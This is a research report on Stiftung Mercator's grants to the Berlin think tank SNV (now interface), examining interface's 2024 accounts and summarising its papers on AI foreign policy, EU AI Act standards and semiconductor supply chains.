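# Stiftung Mercator's funding of AI policy work at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now interface)

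## The two organisations and the grants on record

Stiftung Mercator is a private charitable foundation in Essen, Germany. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), which has been called interface since 2024, is a Berlin think tank that studies information technology and advises policymakers on it. Mercator approved five grants to SNV between 2017 and 2020, and was still among its largest funders in 2024. The money supported work on artificial intelligence and on related subjects such as elections, online platforms and computer chips. It is hard to establish how much went to each, partly because Mercator's published figures are for grants promised, while interface's are for money received.

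### Mercator and SNV

The Schmidts, a family of entrepreneurs from Duisburg, founded Stiftung Mercator in 1996 and named it after the cartographer Gerhard Mercator, who had lived in the city. According to Stiftung Mercator's *Jahresbericht 2019* (2020), a second charity, the Meridian Stiftung, invests the assets the family has set aside for good causes. Meridian also owns Mercator and funds it through ongoing donations, so Mercator can plan much as a foundation with its own endowment would. The family also founded Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, a separate organisation in Zurich. By the end of 2024, Stiftung Mercator had supported 2,160 projects with more than €1.02 billion, according to its annual report for that year.

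Mercator runs some projects itself and also founds institutes, alone or with others, in which it keeps a stake. One of these is the China institute MERICS, and Stiftung Mercator's annual report for 2017 lists a single grant to it of €15 million for 2019 to 2023. SNV is one of a much larger group of outside organisations that receive money for fixed-term projects. Mercator may give such grants only to recognised non-profits and public bodies, normally with headquarters in Germany. Stiftung Mercator tells applicants that companies cannot apply and that individuals receive money only through its own fellowships.

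Within those limits Mercator chooses by theme, and its themes changed in 2020. After an outside evaluation it adopted a strategy called MERCATOR 2025, with four areas of work: climate action, Europe in the world, participation and cohesion, and a new one, digital society. In Stiftung Mercator's annual report for 2020 the directors wrote that they wanted to help adapt the norms by which people live together, defend democracy against the harmful effects of digitalisation, and make people more able and willing to take part in public debate. They discussed AI under multilateralism, as a technology that would bring great changes. In 2022 Mercator founded its own Berlin think tank on democracy and digital change, Agora Digitale Transformation, which Stiftung Mercator's *Inspiring ideas* counts among the year's most important projects.

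SNV's founders set it up in 2008 with the financial crisis in mind. They wanted government, business, academia and civil society to work together on pressing problems. According to interface, SNV turned to technology in 2015 to fill a gap among German think tanks. It writes papers, briefs politicians, speaks at parliamentary hearings and tests its proposals in workshops with outside experts. Its programmes now cover cybersecurity, platform regulation, AI governance, the global chip industry, and digital rights and surveillance. As its focus moved from German to European policy, it renamed itself interface because it wanted a name that people outside Germany could use.

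Both original names contain *Stiftung*, German for "foundation", but neither organisation has that legal form. Mercator is a non-profit limited company backed by a family fortune. SNV is a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*) that depends on grants and contributions. Wolfgang Rohe, who chairs Mercator's executive board, sits on interface's advisory board, as does Ben Scott of Luminate, another large funder. Interface's members and management board are responsible for its strategy, so a seat on the advisory board gives a funder contact with the organisation but doesn't prove control over it.

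### Five grants, 2017 to 2020

For each new grant, Mercator's annual reports normally give the recipient, the term and the *bewilligte Summe* (approved sum), which is the total Mercator commits over the life of the project. The lists for 2017 to 2020 contain five grants to SNV, two of them in the *Jahresbericht 2018*.

| Title | Subject | Term | Approved sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologie und Außenpolitik (Technology and Foreign Policy) | Technology | 2018–2019 | €160,000 | Stiftung Mercator, report for 2018 |
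| Technologie & Außenpolitik II | Technology | 2020–2022 | €130,000 | Stiftung Mercator, report for 2019 |
| KI-Analyseeinheit zu gesellschaftlichen Fragen (AI Analysis Unit on Social Questions) | Technology | 2020–2021 | €98,860 | Stiftung Mercator, report for 2020 |
| Resiliente Wahlen und Demokratie (Resilient Elections and Democracy) | Elections | 2017–2018 | €50,000 | Stiftung Mercator, report for 2017 |
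| Resiliente Wahlen und Demokratie II | Elections | 2018–2019 | €85,000 | Stiftung Mercator, report for 2018 |

The technology grants total €388,860. The two election grants add another €135,000 but are counted separately, because nothing in Mercator's entries connects either of them with AI. The 2017 election grant, worth €50,000, was for SNV to study "fake news" and digital campaigning in Germany.

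Only the grant for the AI analysis unit has AI in its title, and Mercator printed no description of it. The description of the 2018 foreign policy grant is broad and does not mention AI. SNV was to explore how foreign policy actors must adapt in order to use new technologies, and what risks and opportunities those technologies bring. The connection to AI appears in what SNV later published and in another entry in Stiftung Mercator's report for 2018, a donation of €100,000 to the Munich Security Conference for a 2019 side event on "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy". The participants included Ludwig Siegele, whom Mercator had placed as a fellow in the planning staff of the German Foreign Office. So Mercator was already thinking about the two subjects together when it approved SNV's project. It was also paying more than one organisation to work on them, which makes it harder to trace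 any later change in German policy to SNV's grant in particular.

The follow-on grant of €130,000 matters mainly because it extends Mercator's recorded support for the foreign policy work, which began in 2018, from 2019 to 2022. The reports give the grant terms only in calendar years, so a pause of some months is possible.

Mercator filed the first election grant under Europe, the foreign policy follow-on under international understanding, the AI analysis unit under science, and the remaining two grants under "further projects". None of the five came from its digital society programme, and four predate the 2020 strategy. Mercator seems to have come to technology policy through its older interests in diplomacy and democracy, and to have created a programme for it later.

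### How large the grants were

The five grants approved for SNV over four years total €523,860. That is about the size of one average new Mercator grant in 2020, which was €522,000.

Mercator's average grant in 2019 was €434,469, but large grants pushed that figure well above the typical amount. They included €11 million for a research centre that serves the universities of the Ruhr and €7.65 million for a new network for teaching about China in schools. Of the 146 grants Mercator approved that year, 88 were smaller than the €130,000 that SNV received. SNV's grant was mid-sized, larger than those for the many conferences and youth projects on the list and much smaller than those for the institutes Mercator had founded itself.

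Comparison with other AI work is less kind. In 2020 Mercator approved these sums for research and policy projects on AI and digital ethics:

| Project | Recipient | Term | Approved sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of public opinion on AI | Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf | 2021–2024 | €1,140,000 |
| Ethics of digitalisation | Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society | 2020–2022 | €970,000 |
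| European AI Fund | Network of European Foundations | 2020–2023 | €775,000 |
| Digital ethics in research programmes in North Rhine-Westphalia | Center for Advanced Internet Studies | 2021–2024 | €300,000 |
| AI analysis unit | SNV | 2020–2021 | €98,860 |

SNV's share of this list, which comes from Stiftung Mercator's report for 2020, is 3%. The closest comparison is the European AI Fund, which pools money from several foundations to help civil society groups take part in debates on how Europe regulates and uses AI. Mercator committed twice as much to the fund in one decision as it committed to all of SNV's technology projects from 2018 to 2020. It was still funding this kind of work in 2024, when it approved €250,000 for the Network of European Foundations to bring European and American experts on AI policy together. SNV was not Mercator's main vehicle for influencing AI policy in these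 years, if Mercator had one.

Think tank work costs little compared with a four-year university survey, and a small grant can pay for a researcher when a ministry wants advice. The sums show how much Mercator committed to SNV, but they are a poor guide to what SNV achieved with the money.

### The years after 2020

The table of five grants is complete only for 2017 to 2020. No list of individual grants was found for 2021, 2022, 2023 or 2025, and Mercator's online project database could not be accessed. Ten of the 108 new grants from 2024 were checked, and none of those ten went to interface. Grants from before 2017 were not checked.

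Mercator approved 78 new projects in 2021, more than 90 in 2022 by its own count, and 79 in 2023. Including the rest of 2024, the gap covers around 350 grants in which SNV or interface could appear, all from the period when digital society was one of the foundation's main themes.

At least one of them must have gone to SNV or interface. Interface's *Financial Transparency* page, which presents its accounts for 2024, lists €305,000 from Mercator for work on platform regulation, chips and data science. The last of the five known grants ended in 2022, so none of them can be the source. None of their titles mentions chips, either. Mercator must have approved either one grant considerably bigger than any in the table or several grants. The title, term and full amount remain unknown.

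The €305,000 cannot simply be added to the earlier €523,860 to get Mercator's total support, because the first figure is a year's income and the second is approved funding. An approved sum covers a whole project, and Mercator usually pays it out over several years, as Stiftung Mercator (2022) noted in a press release on its 2021 figures. In 2018, for example, it approved €65.2 million and paid out €56.4 million, much of it presumably for projects from earlier years. If Mercator approved €600,000 for interface over three years, its own list would show the full sum once, in the year of the decision, while interface's accounts might show €200,000 in each of the three years. Adding the approved sum to a year's income would then count part of the money twice. Adding only the 2024 figure to the older grants would also leave out whatever interface received in 2023 or 2025.

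### What interface's 2024 accounts establish

Mercator was interface's fourth-largest funder in 2024, behind the Hewlett Foundation in California (€606,000 across two entries), Luminate (€350,000), and the German government's commissioner for culture and the media (€346,000). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, came fifth with €219,000.

Mercator's share of the budget is less clear, because the accounts do not add up. interface states its income for 2024 as €1,856,207. Mercator's €305,000 would be 16% of that. But the amounts that interface lists funder by funder come to about €2,725,000, and of that sum Mercator gave 11%. The gap of roughly €870,000 runs through every category:

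| Category | Stated income | Sum of the amounts listed by funder |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable foundations | €1,345,565 | €1,987,000 |
| Public grants | €350,071 | €456,000 |
| Corporate donations | €25,000 | €35,000 |
| Fees | €87,613 | €241,000 |
| Other income | €47,958 | €6,000 |
| Total | €1,856,207 | €2,725,000 |

There may be an innocent reason, since a charity that receives money in December for the following year's work can list it as received but leave it out of the current year's income. With several multi-year funders, such differences could become large, but they would not obviously explain why "other income" is off in the opposite direction. Asterisks appear beside "Income 2024", "Other income" and "Allocation of funds", but they have no footnote. interface describes the overview as based on audited statements, so the error is most likely in how someone prepared the web page.

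The spending figures support that guess. interface gives its total expenses as €2,508,000 in one table and €2,311,899 in another. The items in the first table add up to €2,311,899, which suggests that the higher total is a mistake. The items in the second table fall €109,645 short of its total, and the percentages add up to only 94, perhaps because a row is missing. Spending of about €2.3 million lies between the two income figures, so it doesn't show which is right. Mercator's contribution equals 13% of that spending. On these figures, Mercator supplied between a ninth and a sixth of interface's money in 2024.

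interface says it does not use corporate money for individual projects, yet it lists €10,000 from the security firm HiSolutions under its cybersecurity programme. Its stated total for corporate donations, €25,000, matches the gift from Siemens alone. The HiSolutions amount is trivial and unrelated to Mercator, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the programme labels in these accounts with some care.

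The labels in interface's funder table are the only evidence of what Mercator's €305,000 was for. Interface assigns the money to three programmes, "Digital Public Sphere and Platform Regulation", "Global Chips Dynamics" and the "Data Science Unit", but does not say how much went to each. It marks the sum as "designated", a status between "restricted" and "unrestricted" that it does not define. In the text above the table, it also credits Mercator with supporting digital rights and surveillance, "Core Development", and artificial intelligence.

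According to the text, Mercator paid for AI work at interface in 2024, but the table shows no such funding unless the data science unit did some of that work. The table's only entry under AI governance is €32,000 from the Carl Zeiss Stiftung, although interface could also have paid for AI research from general funds provided by Hewlett, Luminate and others. The text may describe an older grant, or one that interface books under another heading. The 2025 accounts might have cleared this up, but neither they nor interface's list of current funders was found, although interface usually completes its audit in the second quarter of the following year. For now, the grant for the AI analysis unit of 2020–2021 is the last from Mercator to the think tank that was demonstrably for AI.

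## AI, foreign policy and technical standards: what was published

Mercator's two grants for "Technology and Foreign Policy" almost certainly went to SNV's "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" project. SNV published nine papers under that project name between January 2018 and August 2021 on what German and European diplomats should do about AI. The early papers cover a wide range of topics, while the last is about technical standards, which are published and usually voluntary specifications for how companies should build, test or manage a product.

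### The project and its papers

The project grew out of a workshop that SNV held in Berlin in September 2017 with the German Foreign Office and Mercator. Scott, Heumann and Lorenz developed the discussion into the project's founding paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* (2018). They found that AI was almost absent from the foreign policy agenda, and they focused on economic disruption, autonomous weapons, and democracy and ethics. They argued that ministries should start with the tools they already had, such as embassy reporting, grants and arms control talks. They doubted that a special office for AI would be enough, because AI would affect the work of many departments.

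The paper acknowledges Mercator's financial support, although the workshop took place before Mercator's first recorded grant for this work began. The grant may have covered only the writing, or Mercator may have paid for the workshop separately, in which case it was involved earlier than its list of grants suggests.

SNV then set out four problems for German and European foreign policy in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy*, its online description of the project:

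- Europe depends on other countries for the data, hardware, software and skilled people that AI development needs.
- Governments and companies can use AI, for instance to recognise faces, in ways that violate human rights.
- Diplomats are well placed to follow AI developments abroad, but foreign services need more expertise to do it.
- Political and technical bodies are both shaping international rules for AI, and diplomats need to understand how each kind works.

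SNV lists its partners there as the Foreign Office and the "Mercator Institute", which sounds like the China institute MERICS. The papers include thanks to the Mercator Foundation, and the foundation's grants match the project, so "Institute" is probably a mistake for "Foundation".

Philippe Lorenz, who had managed an SNV project on the labour market, took over this project in June 2018 and ran it for about three years, until it became a broader one on AI governance. Kate Saslow wrote the 2019 paper on AI companies with him and interviewed standards experts for the last brief. A few colleagues helped with research and events.

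| Date | Publication | Mercator in the funding acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2018 | Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy | Yes |
| 26 July 2018 | Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence | Not confirmed |
| 26 September 2018 | Benchmarking National AI Strategies | Not confirmed |
| 9 July 2019 | Demystifying AI & AI Companies | Not confirmed |
| 30 September 2019 | Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights | Not confirmed |
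| 27 July 2020 | Foreign Policy Engagement with African Artificial Intelligence | Not confirmed |
| 15 September 2020 | AI Governance through Political Fora and Standards Developing Organizations | Not confirmed |
| 3 December 2020 | Understanding US Federal AI Policy | Not confirmed |
| 25 August 2021 | AI Standardization and Foreign Policy | Yes, with the Foreign Office |

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung lists the last eight under the project, which is good evidence that Mercator's money helped produce them, though weaker than a named acknowledgement. The final brief, *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy* (Lorenz, 2021), credits the Foreign Office and Mercator together with making the project possible, but gives no amounts. It is therefore safer to say that Mercator helped pay for the project than that it paid for any particular paper.

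### Political forums and standards bodies

In September 2020, Lorenz published *AI governance through political fora and standards developing organisations*, a guide to the bodies working on AI ethics. It covers political forums, such as the United Nations and the OECD, and standards bodies, where companies, experts and national delegations agree on technical standards. The main standards bodies are ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE.

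Governments negotiate in the political forums and often agree only on non-binding principles. Standards bodies mostly serve the private sector, and because they work by consensus, companies are more likely to adopt the standards they produce. For example, a diplomat might spend months negotiating a declaration that AI should be fair while engineers in a standards body decide how to test a system for bias.

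Standards bodies and political forums are connected and discuss some of the same topics. Lorenz points out that the European Commission is a liaison to the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, so it can see documents, attend meetings and propose work, but cannot vote. He told diplomats to follow both standards bodies and political forums because industry standards on AI ethics would probably affect what they could negotiate politically, and because talk about ethics is useless if it never reaches concrete policy. But he wrote that standards bodies were generally closed to diplomats, either because they admitted only the private sector or because taking part required technical knowledge that few diplomats had.

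### The case for diplomats in standards work

In the 2021 brief, Lorenz called for foreign ministries to take part in national standards committees, which send experts and voting delegates to the international bodies. The committees already admit public officials to their working groups, but officials rarely attend, and those who do usually come from economics ministries.

Lorenz's argument starts with how standards turn ethical principles into technical requirements. Engineers cannot test whether a system is "fair" or "transparent" until a working group has agreed on definitions, measurements and procedures. The IEEE published two documents on ethical principles and then began standards projects on transparency, algorithmic bias and systems that fail safely. ISO and IEC were working on bias and on the robustness of neural networks. Because the people who write such definitions decide much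 of what a "fair" system must do in practice, Lorenz considered their work a matter of human rights policy, which foreign ministries already handle.

Standards also let products from different companies work together, and governments can use them to lower trade barriers or misuse them to raise new ones. Lorenz quotes an estimate that having one engineer work on standards proposals and attend meetings around the world costs $300,000 a year. Large companies can afford this much more easily than small ones or charities.

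Lorenz then turns to the balance of power. American companies had led standard-setting in information technology for years. China was taking on more chairmanships and secretariats in international bodies, and was exporting its own standards through its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Lorenz feared that European carmakers and machine builders would come to depend on AI that others controlled. This argument is weaker than the one about human rights because it needs an example of a government that gained power by changing the content of an AI standard, and he gives none. His evidence concerns seats, strategies and market positions.

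Lorenz distinguishes two levels of engagement. A ministry that engages passively collects information through its embassies, national standards committees and companies, or pays outside analysts to do so. It can also give civil society groups grants to attend the meetings. This takes some staff time and money but little technical skill. Active engagement means sending diplomats into working groups, adding foreign policy aims to national standards strategies, and coordinating with other ministries and allied governments. A ministry that does this has to train its diplomats, hire specialists from industry and give senior officials real authority over technology policy.

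Lorenz also recommends a working group across ministries, modelled on a proposal by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The US group would have had five full-time staff from the national standards institute and one from each of six other departments and agencies. That is a large commitment for a subject that, by his account, most European foreign ministries did not treat as a priority. He accepts that in the short term these ministries would have to pick a few topics, such as AI ethics.

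The brief acknowledges limits to this approach. Standards projects can take years, and engineers and companies, used to working from the bottom up, tend to distrust officials who arrive with political goals. Lorenz warns diplomats not to "over-legalize or over-politicize" the standards bodies, which she says cannot fill gaps left by political institutions. She adds that involving more officials would not give standards democratic legitimacy unless a body such as a parliament had formally nominated those officials.

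He does not fully resolve the tension between wanting diplomats to bring human rights into the process and wanting them to follow the rules of an industry forum. He concedes that they could not stop companies from using standards for commercial ends. Diplomats could count on learning early what is coming, but passive engagement would give them much of that knowledge with fewer resources.

### Four strategies compared

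In an annex Lorenz compares the approaches of the United States, China, the EU and Germany:

| | Main standards document | Promotion abroad | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal plan by the national standards institute, 2019 | Strong | Defence and leadership |
| China | White paper on AI standardisation, 2018 | Strong | Economy and leadership |
| EU | Road map by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, 2020 | Medium | Regulation and human-centred AI |
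| Germany | National standardisation road map | Weak | Regulation and human-centred AI |

The Americans wanted standards to serve their economic and security interests, and the Chinese wanted them to help their AI industry grow. The EU document was mainly about protecting European values and harmonising the internal market. Germany largely supported the EU's aims and showed even less interest in the world outside the EU.

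Part of the contrast comes from the choice of documents. Lorenz supplements the American plan with the security commission's report and the Chinese white paper with the Communist Party's proposal for a five-year plan, both statements of national ambition. For the EU and Germany he relies on road maps from standards bodies, which are likely to sound more technical. The finding that European standards strategy lacked a foreign policy dimension may well be right, but the annex alone is not a fair test of it.

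### How a harmonised standard works

Lorenz's best evidence that standards would matter was Article 40 of the EU's draft AI Act, which gave legal weight to harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request). The final Act keeps this mechanism.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is one of the uses that the Act treats as high-risk, so the company must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. It could work out for itself what adequate risk management means and then defend its answer to the authorities. A harmonised standard would give it an easier route, which takes four steps to create:

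1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard on risk management.
2. Their joint committee on AI drafts one and submits it to the national standards bodies for comment.
3. The Commission checks whether the finished standard reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

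Software that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still find a fault, but the company no longer has to justify its whole approach. The presumption applies only to those requirements, so following a standard on risk management would not show that the software meets the requirements on accuracy. The company may also show that it complies in another way, without following the standard.

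In October 2026 EN 18286, which covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, became the first standard for the Act to complete all four steps. EVS, the Estonian standards body, links it mainly to Article 17, which sets duties for providers of high-risk systems. The requirements for the software itself are in Articles 9 to 15, which the European Commission cited when explaining the presumption in its request for standards. Our imaginary company can therefore use EN 18286 to set up its internal procedures, but it still needs other evidence that its software ranks applicants properly.

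### What became of the standards

In 2021 Lorenz noted that the EU expected to have standards ready by the time the Act applied. He thought this might take years, giving diplomats time to learn how standard-setting worked. The standards took longer than the EU had planned.

In May 2023 the Commission finalised its request for standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, report that the joint committee grew to more than 1,000 experts. By November 2025 it had 40 projects published or in progress, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards. To speed things up, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that some standards could skip the final vote if national members had responded well to the draft. Comments on the draft would have to wait for the next version.

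According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The two bodies' standards that our hiring company needs most were further behind. *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft out for comment in May. The cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, reached the same stage that month, with publication planned for January 2027.

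By then the EU had postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems, through an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026. Hiring software and other listed uses now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The remaining high-risk systems have until August 2028. Rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI were not delayed and took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that late standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

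The EU postponed part of its AI law partly because the standards were late, which supports Lorenz's main claim that standards are very important to AI regulation. It does not show that diplomats should have been in the working groups. They might have caught problems early, or they might have added to the disagreements in a committee of 1,000 people.

Later research also supports Lorenz's warning about politics. Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission had intervened in exceptional ways and had even joined working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They argue that such tactics could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standard-setting as a whole. Outsiders cannot fully check their evidence because it includes ten off-the-record interviews as well as more than fifty documents. They identify the Commission's industry and digital technology departments as responsible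 for standards. Political involvement did grow, but the officials they describe came from the economic and technical side of government that Lorenz had wanted diplomats to balance.

### Should standards bodies decide such questions?

Some critics object to lawmakers delegating decisions to standards bodies. A standard on bias, for example, has to address how much bias is acceptable in a system that decides who gets a job interview. Hennessy and Mügge call this a fundamental ethical issue beyond the expertise of standards bodies, and they cite legal scholars who object that private rule-makers face little democratic or judicial oversight. Civil society groups have also accused the European committee of secrecy and of giving in to large technology companies. Hennessy and Mügge acknowledge that lawmakers have good reasons to delegate, because standards bodies have technical expertise and can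 update a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law.

The AI Act thus gives standards bodies some of the work that Lorenz said they could not do. His proposal that foreign ministries pay for civil society groups to take part would help only to a limited extent. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, supports wider participation but concludes that it is unlikely to supply the political and legal guidance needed to interpret the Act's requirements. Providing that guidance would take new institutions or procedures. The Commission's review of each finished standard is a partial political check, but it comes after the experts have made most of the choices.

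The dispute continues. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how EU AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### interface's recent work on AI

interface still writes about the AI Act, though its latest papers are less about diplomacy. In August 2026 interface published a framework for teaching employees about AI, meant to help employers plan for the Act. A data brief on start-ups, industry and the competition for AI talent in Germany followed in September. In October came a policy brief on how ChatGPT fits under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

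interface's listing of these papers names no funder. The ChatGPT brief would suit the programme on platform regulation that Mercator supported in 2024, but a match of subject is not evidence of payment. Without financial records for these years, it remains unknown whether Mercator pays for any of interface's current work on AI governance.

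## Semiconductor supply chains and geopolitics: what was published

SNV began publishing on the chip industry in October 2020, as part of its Technology and Geopolitics project. Its papers explain how countries depend on one another for chips, including those that train and run AI systems, and what Europe should do about it. Governments paid for most of the early work. The only chip paper confirmed to name Mercator is a 2021 study of who does the industry's research, and it credits the foundation for supporting SNV's data science unit.

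### From design to finished chip

The first paper, *The global semiconductor value chain* (Kleinhans and Baisakova, 2020), was a primer for policymakers. Kleinhans and Baisakova wanted to know what "self-reliance" in chips could mean in practice, so they used company reports and market data to find out who dominates each production step.

Semiconductor production has three main steps: design, fabrication, and assembly and testing. Intel does all three itself. Its American rival AMD only designs its processors, while the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them and SPIL packages them.

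AMD's engineers start with x86, the basic set of instructions used by most personal computers. Only AMD, Intel and Taiwan's VIA hold the patents needed to build x86 processors. The engineers also need specialised design software. Three US-based companies dominate that market, one of them owned by Germany's Siemens. Designing a chip for the 5nm generation cost more than $540 million in 2020. The nanometre figures are now mostly marketing names, but a smaller number still means a denser and more advanced chip. The design also has to fit one manufacturer's process, so moving a 7nm design from Samsung to TSMC would mean redoing almost all of it.

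TSMC then builds the circuits on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, in hundreds of steps. Machines deposit a layer of material, project a pattern onto it with light, and etch away what is not needed. In 2019 TSMC had more than half the market for contract chipmaking. Only TSMC and Samsung offered customers processes of 7nm or below.

Chip factories depend on suppliers in other countries. The largest equipment makers are American, Japanese and Dutch, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for chips smaller than 7nm. ASML itself has about 5,000 suppliers, and some parts are available from only one supplier in the world. Japanese companies lead in chemicals and make more than half of all silicon wafers.

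Finally, SPIL cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and puts them in protective packages. Taiwanese companies had 53% of the market for this work in 2019 and Chinese companies more than 19%. It is easier to enter than fabrication because a new packaging line cost $100 million to $200 million in 2018, while TSMC expected its next factory to cost about $19.5 billion.

Those costs largely explain why countries share the work. A factory that expensive has to run almost constantly to pay for itself, so it makes sense for a few manufacturers to serve many designers. Each company can then specialise, which has made the industry efficient and inventive but left it with very few backup suppliers.

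### Choke points

Kleinhans and Baisakova call a technology or process step a "choke point" if only one or two suppliers in the world can provide it. The US government used two choke points against the Chinese company Huawei: it cut off Huawei's chip design subsidiary from American design software, and it forbade manufacturers to make chips for Huawei with American equipment. The manufacturing ban applied even to a Taiwanese factory with a Chinese customer.

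Japan did something similar in July 2019, when it restricted exports of chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea responded by investing in its own production. Exploiting a choke point may therefore make it less useful, because the other side then has a reason to find a replacement.

The primer recommends that governments secure access to foreign suppliers, support domestic companies in key positions, and make the whole chain more resilient. The last two aims can conflict. ASML's monopoly gives Europe leverage, but it also means that a disaster at one company could hold up advanced chipmaking everywhere.

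More recent trade data in EconPol's *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* also show a concentrated industry, with China, Taiwan and South Korea accounting for about half of the world's exports of finished chips. China's role looks larger there than in the primer, partly because exports include the output of foreign-owned factories, while Kleinhans and Baisakova mostly compared companies by their home country.

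### Europe's plan for advanced factories

In 2021 the European Commission set two goals for 2030: a 20% share of the world chip market, and factories in the EU that could make the most advanced chips, down to 2nm. Nineteen member states had already signed a declaration with similar aims. The argument for building such a factory was that Europe relied on Taiwan and South Korea for these chips, and making them at home would protect it if an earthquake or a political crisis cut off supplies.

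Kleinhans (2021), in *The lack of semiconductor manufacturing in Europe*, called the 2nm factory a bad investment because it would have too few customers. He compared production capacity by region, spending on equipment and forecasts of who would buy advanced chips. Companies other than the named large buyers, including all European companies, were forecast to use only 6% of the world's 7nm capacity and 8% of its 5nm capacity in 2021. Europe's share of sales by companies that design chips but don't make them had fallen from 4% in 2010 to 2% in 2020, while American companies had 65%.

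European chipmakers mostly supply carmakers and industrial firms, which often need reliable older chips. Almost half of Europe's production capacity used processes of 180nm or larger, which are more than 20 years old. Kleinhans also argued that an advanced factory would not have prevented the shortage of car chips in 2020 and 2021. Most of those chips use older processes, and an advanced factory would have been busy with other orders anyway.

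A European factory would therefore need American customers, who would soon be able to order from TSMC and Samsung plants in the United States. Kleinhans wanted the EU to spend the money on chip design first. If it insisted on building factories, he thought they should use processes of 14nm and above.

Kleinhans's answer on security is less convincing. He suggested that if Taiwan and South Korea were too risky, Europe could buy from the new American plants. But six months earlier, his own primer had described how the United States used its control of chip technology against foreign companies. A government might reasonably pay for an unprofitable factory as insurance, and Kleinhans says little about what that insurance would be worth.

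Some in the industry were more optimistic. Van Gerven reported in *The only way Europe is getting that leading-edge fab* that Malcolm Penn, an analyst at Future Horizons, thought a 2nm factory in Europe was possible. SEMI (2025), an industry association, later defended the European Chips Act, the law that followed from these plans, pointing out that Europe's share of chip manufacturing had fallen for two decades, which left it dependent on foreign production. SEMI also said the Act had already mobilised significant resources. Its case is worth considering, though the industry it represents stands to gain from the subsidies.

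The results so far are closer to what Kleinhans expected. The Act was supposed to mobilise €43 billion in public and private investment, but Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, counts only €13.75 billion in approved state aid. In 2024, an official EU report predicted that Europe would have 11.7% of the world's manufacturing capacity by 2030, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?*.

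The biggest setback was in Magdeburg, where Intel had planned to spend more than €30 billion on a factory for advanced chips. It halted the project in 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. Bruegel notes that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, cited a lack of customer commitments as a main reason. Kleinhans had identified this problem, but Intel had also fallen behind TSMC and Samsung, so the lack of customers may be due to Intel's weaknesses as much as Europe's.

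He predicted TSMC's actions less accurately. In 2021 he thought a new TSMC factory in the EU was less likely than Intel opening its Irish plants to outside customers. Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, broke ground for a large TSMC plant near Dresden in August 2024, less than a month before Intel halted its project (Fortune, 2025).

### Monitoring, partners and the next Chips Act

SNV also tried to influence the details of the Chips Act while the EU was negotiating it. Under the draft, governments would monitor the supply chain closely to anticipate shortages. *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #1* (Kleinhans, Hess and Denkena, 2022) examined the difficulties of doing this. A month later, *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #2* (Kleinhans, 2022) proposed that governments map the industry over the long term.

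Kleinhans and Julia Hess analysed Europe's foreign technology partnerships in "Chip Diplomacy" (October 2023). Kleinhans returned to EU strategy in July 2024 with "The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions", an opinion piece that called on member states to drive the next steps. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Global Chip Dynamics* lists both under the chips programme. Bruegel cites the opinion piece to support its view that the Act's subsidies do not always match what European industry buys.

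The EU debate has since moved on to a successor law, the Chips Act 2.0. In October 2026 interface published a policy brief on technological sovereignty under the new act, which uses commercial cooperation between South Korea and the EU as its case study. South Korea is an obvious choice because it has the advanced factories that Europe lacks and, according to the primer, no large equipment makers.

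### China's strengths and weaknesses

In June 2021 SNV and the China institute MERICS published a report on how far China depended on foreign chip technology and where it might catch up within five to ten years. Lee and Kleinhans (2021), in *Mapping China’s semiconductor ecosystem in global context*, divided the industry into eight parts: the three production steps and five inputs, namely software, intellectual property, equipment, chemicals and wafers. They rated each part on nine criteria under three headings:

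- Competitiveness covers how much money a part brings in, how hard it is to enter, and whether it benefits other industries.
- National security covers spying, military uses and choke points.
- Resilience covers how easily a failure could spread, and whether another country could replace what was lost.

The ratings help explain decisions that make little commercial sense. Chip equipment, for example, earns relatively little given how hard the market is to enter, but China has a strong reason to make its own because the United States and its allies can cut off supplies. Chip design is a more attractive investment because it is profitable, relatively easy to enter, and has military uses. Those uses also give the United States a reason to hold China back.

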